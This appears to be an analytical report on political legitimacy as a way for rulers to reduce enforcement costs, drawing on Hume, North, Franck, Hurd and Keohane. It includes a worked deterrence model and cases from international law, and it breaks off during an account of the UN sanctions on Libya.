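# Legitimacy as a way to cut the cost of rule, and whether AI would remove the saving

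## What does a ruler save when people obey willingly?

Legitimacy, in political science, is people's belief that they ought to obey a ruler or rule they are subject to. A government with legitimacy still keeps police, courts and an army, but it uses them less because many people pay their taxes and obey the law even when no official is watching. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no government could stand without beliefs of this kind, and economists and political scientists have since described them as reducing the cost of ruling. But to win acceptance, a ruler usually has to follow rules it could break, which means giving up some of what it could otherwise take.

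A purely self-interested ruler would weigh what willing obedience saves against what it takes to win it. A dominant state, meaning one strong enough to impose its will on others by force, makes the same comparison when it decides whether to bind itself by rules that weaker states accept. If artificial intelligence came to watch people, penalise them and run public offices at little expense, a ruler might have less use for people's willingness to obey. How much less depends on what exactly willing obedience saves.

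### What the word means

Lawyers and political scientists use the word "legitimacy" in several ways. Thomas (2013), in *The Concept of Legitimacy and International Law*, separates a legal, a moral and a social sense. A government has legal legitimacy if the law obliges people to submit to it, moral legitimacy if it meets some moral standard, and social legitimacy if people in fact accept it. An international commission judged NATO's intervention in Kosovo "illegal but legitimate", which would be a contradiction if the word had only its legal sense. Critics such as the international lawyers James Crawford and Martti Koskenniemi complain that speakers exploit this looseness. Thomas answers that a careful writer can state each time what is legitimate, in whose eyes and on what grounds.

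Only the social sense of legitimacy matters when counting the costs of rule. A police budget can shrink when people believe in the law, whether or not a philosopher would agree with them. The political scientist Ian Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, uses the word this way, to mean an actor's belief that a rule or institution "ought to be obeyed". The belief may rest on what the rule requires, or on who made it and how.

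Legitimacy in this sense is separate from justice, and a ruler can have either without the other. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, point out that legitimacy implies only that the population goes along with the exercise of power, and that governments have often drawn on it to win support for morally dubious laws.

Legitimacy is also separate from the two other reasons for obeying that Hurd distinguishes, coercion (fear of punishment) and self-interest (the benefits of obeying outweigh those of disobeying). A driver who waits at a red light at three in the morning may be afraid of a patrol car, may not want a truck to hit her, or may believe that people should stop at red lights. Without patrol cars, the frightened driver would go, and if the road were visibly empty, the prudent one would too. The driver who believes in the rule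 would still wait, without the state spending anything to enforce it. Real people mix these motives, and an onlooker can't tell which ones made a driver stop. A quiet and law-abiding population is therefore weak evidence of legitimacy, since fear can produce the same behavior.

### From following rules to saving money

The case for self-restraint by a selfish ruler is that it reduces spending on enforcement. When the ruler commits itself to rules and keeps them, its subjects come to accept its power as rightful, so they obey with less watching and fewer threats. If any of these steps fails, the ruler has restrained itself and saved nothing.

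Levi and colleagues distinguish citizens' sense of obligation to obey ("value-based legitimacy") from the obedience that follows from it ("behavioral legitimacy"). They trace the sense of obligation to two judgements. The first is whether the government is trustworthy: whether its leaders mean to keep their promises, its officials are honest and able, and it delivers services such as roads, clean water and safety from crime. The second is whether its procedures are fair, which depends largely on officials applying the rules evenly and openly and treating people with respect. By their account, Britain got its first income tax only once citizens believed that the money would reach the public treasury. In Tanzania and Uganda, people widely evaded taxes that most thought grossly unjust.

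Levi and colleagues tested their model on the 2005 round of the Afrobarometer, a face-to-face survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. Respondents who thought their government trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. This is good support for a link between how citizens see a government's conduct and whether they believe in its authority. But the survey recorded only what people said they were willing to do. It contains no tax returns or police budgets, so it can't show whether people actually complied or whether their governments saved money. Levi and colleagues assume that a government without legitimacy has to spend more on monitoring and enforcement, but they don't estimate how much more. It is also unclear whether the answers express belief in the government's authority. A farmer who defers to the tax office because the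 government has just piped water to her village may believe in its authority, or she may think she is getting a fair bargain and stop deferring when the water stops. If her obedience is self-interested in this way, the ruler has to keep providing benefits to maintain it.

Keeping rules is only one way for a ruler to be seen as legitimate. Levi and colleagues mention charisma, but set it aside because they want to explain authority that rests on law. Ambrosino and Fiori (2018), in *Ideologies and beliefs in Douglass North's theory*, add propaganda and control of the media and schools, which a government can use to change what people already believe. A ruler looking for the easiest way to win acceptance would consider all of these. Restraint has the advantage of being hard to fake. Any ruler can promise to govern well, but one who lets a parliament control the budget makes the promise difficult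 to go back on, which gives subjects some reason to believe it.

### Hume, Weber and North on the cost of rule

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume asked why the few govern the many so easily when the many are always stronger. He answered that rulers have nothing to support them except what people think, so government is founded "on opinion only". He applied this to tyrannies too. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his own guards, the mamluks or the praetorians, "like men, by their opinion".

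Hume argued that fear is secondary to opinion as a basis for government. A tyrant can overpower few people by his own strength, and he is frightening because others will act on his orders. Fear of him cannot be what first makes them join him, because until they do there is little to fear. Rewards cannot first win them over either, because nobody hopes for favours from a man who does not yet hold power. Hume concluded that fear, self-interest and affection can strengthen a government that already rests on opinion but cannot create one.

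This is a stronger claim than the claim that legitimacy saves money, because it makes some amount of belief a condition of ruling at all. It is also narrower, because the only people whose belief is indispensable are those holding the weapons, who may be few. Hume also meant more by opinion than legitimacy. His "opinion of right", the belief that a ruler is entitled to power, fits the definition, but his "opinion of interest", the belief that the existing government is about as advantageous as any that could easily replace it, is closer to self-interest. He also allowed that a ruler's power may rest on "the presumed opinion of others". A guard who privately thinks the emperor is a fraud will still obey if he expects the other guards to obey. An army of such men could hold together for some time with almost no believers in it, though it might also dissolve within hours if they stopped expecting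 each other to obey.

Max Weber, the German sociologist, wrote of the "generally observable need of any power, or even advantage of life, to justify itself". Hurd, who quotes the line, thinks the powerful probably justify themselves because it takes fewer resources than forcing everyone to obey. That may be so, but Weber's line also covers people who are merely fortunate and have nobody to subdue, which suggests that people justify themselves for reasons besides saving resources. The fact that rulers everywhere try to look legitimate is therefore only modest evidence that looking legitimate benefits them.

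Douglass North, an American economic historian, made the claim about cost most plainly. In *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981), as Ambrosino and Fiori report, he held that the more a society's shared beliefs lend legitimacy to its institutions, the lower the "costs of maintenance of an existing order". People who share those beliefs respect property, honour contracts, meet their civic duties and do not drop litter, so the state is spared the expense of making them. In *Ideology and Political/Economic Institutions*, North (1988) argued that people have a great deal of room to cheat because measuring what they do and enforcing agreements are both costly. Whether they cheat depends partly on whether they think the rules are fair. As evidence, he pointed to the heavy spending by politicians, employers and labour leaders on persuading people that arrangements are fair or unfair,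 and to a good deal of schooling, which would be hard to explain if such beliefs changed nothing. He added that people's beliefs hardly matter where measurement and enforcement cost very little.

### A model of the saving

A small model, with numbers invented only for illustration, makes the comparison between saving and price exact. It assumes that a person breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. This is the standard account of deterrence, which the economist Gary Becker put in its modern form in 1968.

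Suppose a ruler has N subjects, each of whom would gain g by breaking a certain rule. The ruler checks a share p of them at random, at a cost of c per check, and anyone caught pays a penalty F. A rule-breaker can expect to lose p × F, so breaking the rule stops being worthwhile when p × F reaches g. The ruler therefore needs to check a share g/F of the subjects, at a total cost of N × c × g/F.

If subjects believe the rule is right, they lose something by breaking it even if nobody finds out. This loss is m in the model. Hurd describes the "psychic costs" of breaking a rule that one has made one's own. North proposed measuring the strength of such convictions by the premium people will pay rather than take a free ride, which is roughly the same quantity. The temptation falls to g − m, so a checking rate of (g − m)/F is enough. The ruler therefore saves N × c × m/F on monitoring.

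Suppose there are 1,000,000 subjects, a gain of 100 from breaking the rule, a penalty of 1,000 and a cost of 50 per check.

| | Subjects indifferent to the rule (m = 0) | Subjects who believe in it (m = 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking rate needed | 10% | 2% |
| Number of checks | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of checking | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The belief saves the ruler 4,000,000.

The last two quantities in the sum are the cooperation benefit, B, and the price of legitimacy, R. B is the effort, judgement, information and loyalty that willing people supply and that force obtains badly. North described something similar when he contrasted workers who shirk, steal and sabotage with workers who keep to the spirit of an agreement as well as its letter. Levi and colleagues give examples from government, including volunteering for military service and following health rules in an epidemic. R is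 what the ruler gives up to be accepted: gains forgone through restraint, concessions, and the resources spent on justifying its rule. In *Of the Origin of Government*, Hume observed that the sultan was master of any subject's life and fortune but could not impose new taxes, while the king of France could tax as he pleased but would have found it dangerous to attack his subjects' lives and fortunes. Both held power through their subjects' opinions and had to leave alone whatever those opinions protected.

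Legitimacy pays if

N × c × m/F + B > R.

If acceptance costs 2,000,000, the ruler in the example comes out 2,000,000 ahead even if B is zero. The ruler would break even at m = 40, where conviction offsets two-fifths of the temptation, so the subjects need not be devout. Once m reaches g, nobody needs checking and stronger belief saves nothing more, so the monitoring saving can never exceed the 5,000,000 that the ruler would otherwise have spent on checks. If acceptance cost more than that, or if checks became so cheap that the whole monitoring bill was small, the cooperation benefit would have to justify the price.

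The result depends on several simplifications, one of which is that all subjects are alike. Suppose that half of them believe in the rule (m = 80), half do not (m = 0), and the ruler cannot tell which is which. The ruler must still check 10 per cent to deter everybody, and so saves nothing, even though half the population would obey with very little checking. If the ruler checks only 2 per cent, half a million people break the rule. A ruler who could tell the two groups apart would check each at its own rate and spend 3,000,000, saving 2,000,000, which in this example just covers the price. How many people hold a belief can therefore matter more than how strongly the average person holds it.

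The subjects are also risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 the same as a certain loss of 20. People who dislike risk need less checking than the model's subjects do, so enforcement costs the ruler less to begin with and willing obedience saves less.

The model assumes that punishment costs the ruler nothing, so harsher penalties could replace legitimacy. If the ruler raised the penalty to 10,000, it could deter even indifferent subjects by checking 1 per cent of them, at a cost of 500,000. Belief in the ruler's legitimacy would then save only 400,000, far less than it costs. In the model, severe penalties with rare checks are therefore cheaper than either legitimacy or thorough policing. In practice, prisons cost money, officials punish innocent people by mistake, and harsh treatment breeds resentment, all of which limit how severe penalties can be. How much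 a ruler should spend on gaining acceptance depends a good deal on that limit.

Finally, the model holds m fixed however closely the ruler watches, but closer watching might strengthen or weaken belief in the ruler's legitimacy. Levi and colleagues argue that people comply more readily when they expect the state to catch and punish those who do not. They cite an explanation that credits Chile's stronger tax administration for its better tax compliance than Argentina's. On that view, a ruler who cuts checks from 100,000 to 20,000 may weaken the belief as honest taxpayers notice cheats going unpunished. Hurd, by contrast, argues that each use of coercion makes unforced obedience less likely the next time. If he is right, heavy checking backed by threats weakens the belief that would have made the checks unnecessary.

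The model covers a single period, but Hurd holds that legitimacy costs more than coercion in the short run and less in the long run. Suppose the sums in the example are yearly and belief takes three years of restraint to form. During those years the ruler pays 2,000,000 a year while still bearing the full cost of checking, so it is 6,000,000 down when the belief forms. It then gains 2,000,000 a year and needs three more years to recover. On these figures, a ruler that doubts it will stay in power for six years would do better to rely on its police.

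## Why do states follow rules that nobody enforces?

Most rules of international law have no police force behind them, so they offer a rough test of how far obedience can go without enforcement. In the model of the monitoring saving, the expected penalty p × F would be close to zero, so only belief in a rule would restrain a state that gained by breaking it. Yet most states keep most of the rules much of the time. In *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), the American international lawyer Thomas Franck found this more puzzling than the obedience of citizens, whose governments can punish them. States sometimes comply, or at least profess to, even against their short-term interest.

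Franck argued in *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990) that states comply more with a rule the more legitimate it appears to them. He called this pressure to obey without force "compliance pull". An article on the Gulf War, *Security Council Resolution 678 and Persian Gulf Decision Making*, quotes the book's definition of legitimacy as a property of a rule or institution that "itself exerts a pull toward compliance" because those it addresses believe that it was created and operates by accepted principles of "right process". Franck thus places legitimacy in the rule itself, unlike Hurd, who places it in those who believe the rule is legitimate. Franck also ties this belief to procedure and treats the justice of a rule's content separately.

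### What makes a rule pull

In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995), Franck restated the four properties that he thought draw states to comply with a rule: determinacy, symbolic validation, coherence and adherence.

A determinate rule makes plain what it requires. This strengthens the pressure to comply, because a state that wants to break a vague rule can read it generously and claim to be complying. The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf let a coastal state claim the seabed out to a depth of 200 metres, or further wherever the depth allowed anyone to exploit the resources, so the limit moved as drilling improved. Franck thought this in a sense established no rule at all. The negotiators had hidden their disagreement and left later practice to settle it. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea instead gave each coastal state 200 nautical miles, or more where the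 continental margin runs further, with a cap measured partly from the line where the sea is 2,500 metres deep.

Franck also pointed to a defence that American lawyers chose not to use. When the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, it added the Connally reservation, which excluded any matter that the United States itself determined to be domestic. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued over the mining of its harbours. Washington could have ended the case by declaring the mining a domestic matter. Its lawyers argued instead that the dispute was already before other bodies, that it was political, and that Nicaragua had never properly accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Court rejected every argument, and the United States lost on jurisdiction in 1984 and on the merits in 1986. Franck inferred that "domestic" was too clear a word for any lawyer to apply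 to another country's harbours. This is good evidence of what lawyers will say in court but much weaker evidence of what states will do, since the word's clarity had not prevented the mining, and in January 1985 the State Department declared the dispute unsuitable for any court.

Symbolic validation comes from the rituals, emblems and signs of age that mark a rule or an office as part of the established order. United Nations peacekeepers have stood between hostile forces in Kashmir, Cyprus and the Golan Heights, often with too few weapons to defend themselves. Franck judged that their blue helmets restrained armies more than their military strength could explain. The emblem gives little protection where the parties have not decided to stop fighting, and it weakens each time peacekeepers join the fighting themselves.

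A rule's age has a similar effect. When Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran argued that the embassy had earlier helped the Shah's brutal secret police. Neither the International Court of Justice nor the Security Council would consider whether this excused the seizure, because diplomatic immunity was so old and so central to relations between states. Breaking a newer or more makeshift rule would have been easier to justify. But Iran still held the hostages until it reached a settlement with Washington in January 1981, so the rule had much more influence on onlookers than on the government that had broken it.

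A rule is coherent when it treats like cases alike and any exceptions follow principles used elsewhere in the law. Franck imagined a debt-relief plan that forgave only countries whose names begin with A to M. The other countries would have little reason to respect it. He borrowed from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin the idea that people may prefer a consistent rule they dislike to an arbitrary compromise. Dworkin would rather the law imposed strict liability for accidents on makers of both washing machines and cars than on only one of them, even if he opposed strict liability itself.

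An exception based on a principle can leave states just as willing to follow a rule. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 (GATT) forbade members to favour some trading partners over others, but members later allowed preferential access for goods from poor countries. Franck thought this exception coherent because it served the agreement's purpose of increasing trade for all and because other bodies make similar exceptions. The United Nations, for instance, charges its least developed members lower dues.

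Adherence is the connection between a particular rule and the higher rules that govern how states make, interpret and apply law. Without that connection, an agreement is only a bargain between its parties, with little to support it once one of them stops gaining. Franck's main example is the duty to keep treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains this duty, but if the Convention were its only source, a state could escape all its treaties by renouncing the Convention. No state claims it can do this. Franck concluded that the duty comes with membership of the community of states. He saw the same reasoning in a 1988 case, which arose after Congress ordered the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission in New York, contrary to the United States' agreement with the United Nations. All the judges of the International Court of Justice, including the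 American, held that a state cannot escape a treaty by passing a domestic law.

### The cost of exempting oneself

Franck wrote about order and fairness, but his argument also has a consequence for cost. When coastal states keep within the seabed limits set by a treaty, no navy has to enforce them. In the model, a clear rule reduces the cost of enforcement in two ways. It strengthens the conviction m, and it makes each check cheaper because an inspector can tell more quickly whether anyone has broken the rule. A dominant state that likes the existing rules gets a good deal of obedience to them without paying for it.

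This gives a dominant state a reason to keep the rules itself. If it openly breaks one, it can claim a right that no other state has, but the rule then treats like cases differently. Or it can appeal to a general principle, which other states can then use too. The notes to *Legitimacy in the International System* give an example of the second approach. The United Nations Charter bans aggressive force and permits self-defence. Soviet doctrine also allowed wars of liberation, and in 1973 the General Assembly endorsed colonial peoples' right to struggle by "all necessary means". In Franck's reading, a 1985 speech by the American diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick revived the old doctrine of the just war on behalf of the United States. These cases show that a principle broad enough to excuse one bloc's wars could also excuse its rival's, though they do not prove that one exception caused the next.

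Some evidence about individuals supports the idea that violations spread. *If others abide by the rule, I follow suit* (Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, 2021) reports that people follow even clearly arbitrary rules just because they are in force, but become more inclined to break them as more of their peers do. Governments may not react the same way to a single powerful violator.

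The American attacks on Iran in 2026 suggest that a state loses something by exempting itself from the rules, though perhaps not much. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Britain at first cited international law in refusing to support the attacks. After an attack on its base in Cyprus, it allowed American forces to use British bases for limited defensive action against Iranian missile sites. The legal objection delayed a useful ally's help and affected its terms, but gave way when Britain's own security was at stake. The United States kept offering legal justifications. According to a later Just Security analysis, these were unpersuasive, and American enforcement of a naval blockade of Iran may have violated the UN Charter against four further countries. On 29 May an American aircraft disabled a Gambian-flagged ship by firing a missile into its engine room.

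Franck's argument implies that such conduct makes it harder for the United States to hold other states to the same rules. It gives no way to estimate how much harder, and a state strong enough to ignore a rule may decide that doing so is still worthwhile.

### Whether the argument is circular

Franck's 1990 book led many international lawyers to write about legitimacy, but also drew sharp criticism. Thomas reports that Koskenniemi, reviewing it in 1992, dismissed legitimacy as a recent innovation for which Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau had no use. Thomas replies that at most the word was new, since political philosophers had long discussed the idea under other names.

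The American political scientist Robert Keohane made a more serious criticism in a 1996 lecture. Keohane (2002), in *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World*, objected that Franck measures a rule's legitimacy by its power to secure compliance and then uses legitimacy to explain compliance. If obedience is the only evidence that a rule is legitimate, its legitimacy cannot explain why states obey it.

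The best reply is that an observer can assess the four properties before finding out whether anyone obeyed. A reader can see that the 1982 text on the continental shelf is more precise than the 1958 one without knowing what any state did afterwards. Keohane himself later helped design such a measure. In a chapter, he, Kenneth Abbott and three others defined "legalization" by how binding a rule is, how precise it is, and how far states delegate its interpretation to third parties. They deliberately left compliance out of the definition so that researchers could ask whether legalization increases it. For example, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere scores high on obligation and precision and very low on delegation, whether or not its members have kept it.

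Borry (2018), in *Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following*, took a similar approach to rules inside organisations, using an experiment and a survey. As the title indicates, people followed rules more when the rules were formalised and consistent. This supports two of Franck's claims about what makes rules effective, though employees have managers over them and states mostly have no comparable authority above them.

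The reply removes the circularity, but it doesn't show that the properties cause states to obey. Precision and obedience may both come from prior agreement. In Franck's own account of the continental shelf, the 1958 text was vague because the parties disagreed. Governments that already agree can write precise rules, and would probably keep them anyway. To separate the effect of precision from that of agreement, researchers would need to compare rules that differed in precision but had about the same level of agreement among states. Franck instead illustrated his theory with selected cases.

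### Self-interest as a rival explanation

Even if the four properties do affect behaviour, states may be obeying for selfish reasons. Keohane imagines a world in which belief in rules has no effect. Governments judge their interests well, a few powerful states write most of the rules and try to enforce them, and many rules solve coordination problems, in which each state wants to follow the rule as long as the others do. Most states would still comply most of the time, because governments would rarely make agreements that were neither in their interest nor backed by a powerful state's threats. General compliance, Franck's starting point, is therefore weak evidence for legitimacy. The same reasoning applies to Franck's example of peacekeepers, who do best where both sides already want a truce.

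States have an obvious selfish reason to respect diplomatic immunity, one of Franck's best examples. In 1987 Congress considered a bill to let American courts try foreign diplomats for violent crimes. The State Department opposed it, arguing that it would breach the United States' obligations and invite harmful retaliation against Americans abroad. Either reason would have been enough, and we cannot tell from the Department's statement which one motivated it.

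Some of what Franck calls compliance pull is self-interest, as this report uses the term. He argues that clear rules are hard to evade partly because few states want to be seen obviously violating them. A state that obeys for this reason is protecting its reputation and need not believe in the rule. Zimmermann (2025) connects reputation with the interpretation of rules in *Self-Presentation in International Law*, and finds a hint of the connection, in a note, in Franck's 1988 article. This kind of obedience still requires little from a ruler, but it depends on somebody watching.

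Reputation, however, explains less than it first appears to, and Franck's defenders can use Keohane's own analysis to show this. Following the lawyer Philip Heymann, Keohane notes that a violation damages a state's reputation only if someone whose reaction matters learns of it, and deters the state only if the expected damage exceeds the gain. Governments may also prefer a reputation for toughness. They can argue that one broken promise is no evidence about the others, as American negotiators did at Ghent in 1814, when they assured Britain that expansion into Indian lands implied no threat to British territory. A dominant state risks even less, because others must deal with it whatever they think of it. After 1945 the United States was, for its Western partners, "the only game in town". If such a state keeps a burdensome rule that it could break without much loss, reputation is unlikely to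 be the whole reason.

Keohane also concedes that explanations from interest can be as circular as Franck's, since writers often infer a state's interests from its behaviour and then use those interests to explain the behaviour. He adds that interests change, and that joining an institution may alter what a government wants. He thinks this may be why the European Union's authority grew even though its rules were so demanding. He concludes that belief and interest both matter, and that institutions work best when they make both favour the same behaviour. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, though it leaves open how much states would still obey if their interests and beliefs conflicted.

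Harold Koh, an American international lawyer, thought the explanation lacked a mechanism. In "Why Do Nations Obey International Law?", a 1997 review of Franck's *Fairness* and another book, he argued that governments deal with one another repeatedly, argue over what a rule means, and gradually absorb it into their own law. A state's own courts and officials then apply the rule. The dispute over the Palestinian mission ended this way in June 1988, when a federal judge in New York read the American statute narrowly enough to let the mission stay open. If Koh is right, some international rules do have enforcers, who are paid by the states that obey the rules.

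### States that can enforce

Franck studied a world in which no state could enforce the rules generally. His evidence shows that acceptance can partly replace force where force is missing or too expensive. He offers little evidence on whether acceptance is still worth having when force is available and cheap, which is what a dominant state would want to know.

Research on why people obey domestic law may provide part of the answer. Franck quotes a 1990 study of American communities by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who concluded that people who think an authority has the right to dictate their behaviour feel committed to obeying whether or not they risk punishment. These people live under police and courts, so they can evidently obey willingly even where there is an enforcer. But Tyler studied the people subject to the rules, so his work does not show that whoever controls the police will restrain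 itself to keep their acceptance.

The best evidence in Franck's material that states follow rules nobody enforces comes from diplomatic immunity, because a host government can nearly always overpower the foreign embassies in its capital. In 1984 someone inside the Libyan mission in London shot and killed a British policewoman. Britain had the strength to arrest everyone in the building, but it expelled them and closed the mission. It obeyed the rule even though doing so caused it serious political damage. But British diplomats in Tripoli and many other capitals depended on the same rule. A state that no other government dared to retaliate against would lack that reason to hold back.

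## Why is authority cheaper than coercion?

Hurd argues in his 1999 article on legitimacy that ruling by force may take a lot of resources even when the ruler has no retaliation to fear. He compares fear, self-interest and belief as ways of getting people to obey. By "authority" he means power that those subject to it regard as legitimate. When a ruler has authority, most people obey as a matter of course, so the ruler only has to police the occasional offender. Hurd is writing about relations between states, but he takes the three mechanisms from the study of domestic societies. He treats them as pure types that real societies always mix.

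### Societies built on fear, benefits and belief

Coercion works through unequal physical strength. People who obey out of fear care about a rule's content only because it tells them what will be punished. Hurd takes his classic example from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who thought that people could escape constant violence only by handing nearly all their means of force to one sovereign. Hobbes's subjects agree to this, but Hurd still counts it as coercion because they join out of fear of one another, obey out of fear of the sovereign, and owe obedience only while the sovereign stays overwhelmingly strong. Hurd expects a society built mainly on fear to spend enormous amounts on surveillance and enforcement, and to get little obedience wherever the enforcers are not looking.

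A ruler who relies on self-interest arranges incentives so that obeying is each person's best option. Someone who obeys out of self-interest is better off than she would be under any other available option, even if somebody else has removed better ones, whereas someone who gives in to a threat is worse off than before it was made. In practice the two are hard to separate, because people respond to both threats and offers by comparing how they would fare if they complied or refused.

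Immanuel Kant thought that well-arranged incentives could keep even a nation of devils at peace. Hurd expects such a peace to be fragile, because the devils would keep recalculating their interests and value any relationship only for what it brought them. They would leave as soon as they got a better offer, so the ruler would always have to offer them more than any rival did.

Belief in legitimacy works through what Hurd calls internalisation, in which a person takes an outside standard into her own idea of what she wants. She then obeys out of habit, and would have to think before breaking the rule. Hurd therefore rejects a popular test of legitimacy, which asks whether people obey a rule against their own interests, because someone who has internalised the rule no longer feels that conflict. People with a firm view of what is legitimate may still disobey laws that violate it. Citizens who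 have internalised a constitution might pay their taxes without being watched and also refuse the orders of a president who cancels an election.

Hurd thinks that most social structures start in coercion or self-interest and acquire legitimacy later, and that this may be true of every modern liberal democracy. He argues that once people have internalised the rules, the cost of ruling them changes.

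### What makes force expensive

People who obey out of fear do so only where the ruler can see and reach them, so the ruler has to pay for watching wherever it wants obedience. If human police and inspectors do the watching, covering twice as many places costs roughly twice as much in wages. Hurd expects people to disobey where these officers can't see them, and such places exist because no ruler can afford an officer on every corner. Both the wage bill and the disobedience depend on human enforcers, and both would fall if watching became cheap.

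Coercion also raises the cost of rule by causing resentment. Threats often push people to act against what they think is right, so force produces resistance along with obedience. This is why Hurd expects one use of force to make the next more necessary. Because the resentment comes from the people being ruled, it could arise whoever or whatever carried out the punishment. But it becomes expensive only when people can act on it, such as by hiding income, sabotaging work or rebelling. If enforcement were thorough enough to prevent all such acts, the population might be furious without any effect on the budget. Hurd takes the point about resentment from studies of complex organisations and does not estimate how fast the cost grows.

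People forced to work also do poorly at tasks that need creativity or enthusiasm. Hurd quotes Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, two American political scientists, who held that rulers can exercise some kinds of control without legitimacy but are badly handicapped by the lack of it. They thought legitimacy helped organisations that need "enthusiasm, loyalty, discretion, decentralization, and careful judgment". An overseer can count the bricks a forced labourer lays, but without redoing the work he cannot easily tell whether an intelligence analyst has thought hard about a report or an official in a distant province has settled a dispute sensibly. Cheaper surveillance would help him little, because it would show that the analyst was at her desk but not that she had kept her best idea to herself. This part of the argument holds for as long as rulers need people to do such work.

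Hurd compares legitimacy only with coercion here, but a ruler could also pay for good work. Companies get inventive work from employees who do not think the company has any special right to rule them. So the failure of force does not prove that only belief in the ruler's legitimacy will succeed. Such belief probably keeps an advantage where a rival might offer the general or the scientist more money, and where results are hard to judge, since bonuses also depend on measuring results.

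Belief may also help with joint efforts that benefit everyone but that each person would rather leave to others. People who have come to feel a duty to contribute think it sensible to do their share, so the ruler need not bribe or threaten each of them.

Hurd concludes that few complex societies rest mainly on coercion. Those that do, he argues, tend to either collapse or reduce their use of force by making some practices legitimate. He gives no time scale, so a coercive government that lasts forty years does not refute him. He also does not consider that such a government might reduce its use of force by buying people off.

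### Rulers who cannot wait

According to Hurd, legitimacy is cheaper than coercion only in the long run, which matters a great deal to a selfish ruler. He does not say why it costs more at first, but the model suggests that the ruler has to bear the costs of both restraint and policing until people believe the rule is legitimate. Fear, by contrast, works as soon as the threat is credible.

A general who has just seized the capital and expects a counter-coup within the year has good reason to rely on his soldiers, because most of the benefit of restraint would go to whoever replaces him. Relying on force may also shorten his time in power by provoking resistance, which would give him even less reason to try to win acceptance next year. A dynasty, a ruling party or a civil service that expects to outlast its current leaders can wait longer for the benefits of restraint.

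A ruler who inherits legitimacy may be tempted to break the government's own rules, because people who obey out of habit will not all stop at the first violation. A leader with two years left in office could take what the rules forbid, benefit from the old obedience while it lasts, and leave a successor to deal with its loss. An observer would see light policing and law-abiding citizens, even though the government was doing nothing to sustain either.

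### Looking for a belief

The saving from people's belief in a government's right to rule is hard to confirm, because observers cannot see why people obey, and people may not know themselves. Indriðason and Kristinsson (2018) point out in *Rational legitimacy* that most governments argue for their right to rule in order to increase compliance, and often threaten force as well, which makes the saving even harder to confirm.

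Hurd discusses five ways to look for legitimacy among states. A researcher could, for example, count how often states keep a rule, but a high rate fits all three motives for compliance. She could ask officials why they complied, but they may want to look like good international citizens or hard-headed defenders of the national interest. She could also study excuses, since a government that breaks a rule and denies it seems to grant the rule some standing. But the excuse may be lip service, and no one can say how much lip service makes a rule legitimate.

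The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe suggested judging an institution's legitimacy by whether other centres of power help it when it is threatened, as when an army declares its loyalty to the constitution during a crisis. But the generals may do so because they are afraid or expect a reward. The remaining method is to argue that some existing order would be impossible without legitimacy, either because fear and self-interest cannot explain it or because it collapses when legitimacy is lost.

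Hurd thinks none of these methods is conclusive, because almost any result has more than one plausible reading. In 1994, for example, the Security Council was considering sanctions on North Korea that would have stopped Koreans in Japan from sending money home. They sent between $600 million and $1.8 billion a year to a country whose annual product was about $20 billion. Japan worked to delay or weaken the sanctions, yet announced in advance that it would obey whatever the Council decided. Hurd reads this as a strong sign that Japan accepted the Council's authority, but he grants that Japan may have wanted to look like a good candidate for a permanent seat.

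He adds that the same difficulty faces anyone who claims that states obey from fear or self-interest, so neither motive should be assumed by default. This is a fair point about explanation, but a ruler deciding whether to spend resources on legitimacy needs better evidence than a tie between theories.

Hurd argues that most governments respect one another's borders because they have internalised the rule and take borders for granted. He reaches this conclusion by ruling out force and self-interest. If only force upheld the rule, strong states would conquer weak ones. No Canadian defence programme could stop an American invasion, and many borders in Western Europe are undefended after centuries of war. Yet when Hurd wrote, he could count only one state, South Vietnam, that conquest had eliminated since 1945. If self-interest upheld the rule, foreign ministries would constantly be working out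 whether an invasion would benefit them, but he finds that they hardly ever consider it.

Hurd rules out force more convincingly than he rules out self-interest. He lists several selfish reasons for leaving neighbours alone: conquering a modern economy may not pay, voters may object, war disrupts trade, and a reputation for keeping rules helps in later negotiations. If these reasons all strongly favoured peace, a government would not need to keep recalculating. Most people never consider robbing a bank, and some of them may have decided long ago that it wasn't worth the risk. If Hurd is right about borders, though, the saving must be very large, because neighbours with an open frontier can do without the armies that would otherwise face each other across it.

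### The sanctions on Libya

A dispute that ran from 1992 to 2003 shows in more detail how costs change when legitimacy declines. *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (Hurd 2005) reconstructs the dispute from United Nations documents and press reports, and Hurd returned to it in his 2007 book *After Anarchy*.

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Western intelligence agencies later identified two Libyan agents as central to the plot. In January 1992 the Security Council urged Libya to surrender the suspects, disclose what it knew, pay compensation and give up terrorism. When Libya did not comply, the Council banned flights to and from the country and arms sales to it that March. In November 1993 it froze some Libyan assets and stopped transfers of oil technology. It left oil exports alone because several European countries needed them. Italy,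 for example, bought about a quarter of its imported oil from Libya.

The sanctions legally bound every member of the United Nations, but the Council depended on governments to turn away aircraft and freeze accounts, and could not force them to do so. The United States, Britain and France, which sponsored the sanctions, therefore worked to present them as the will of the whole world. They delayed their first resolution from December to January so that Cuba and Yemen, two likely opponents, would have left the Council. The resolution then passed unanimously, a fact American diplomats often mentioned afterwards. The sponsors told other governments that terrorism threatened international peace, that the sanctions were fair and proportionate, and that ignoring the Council would damage the United Nations.

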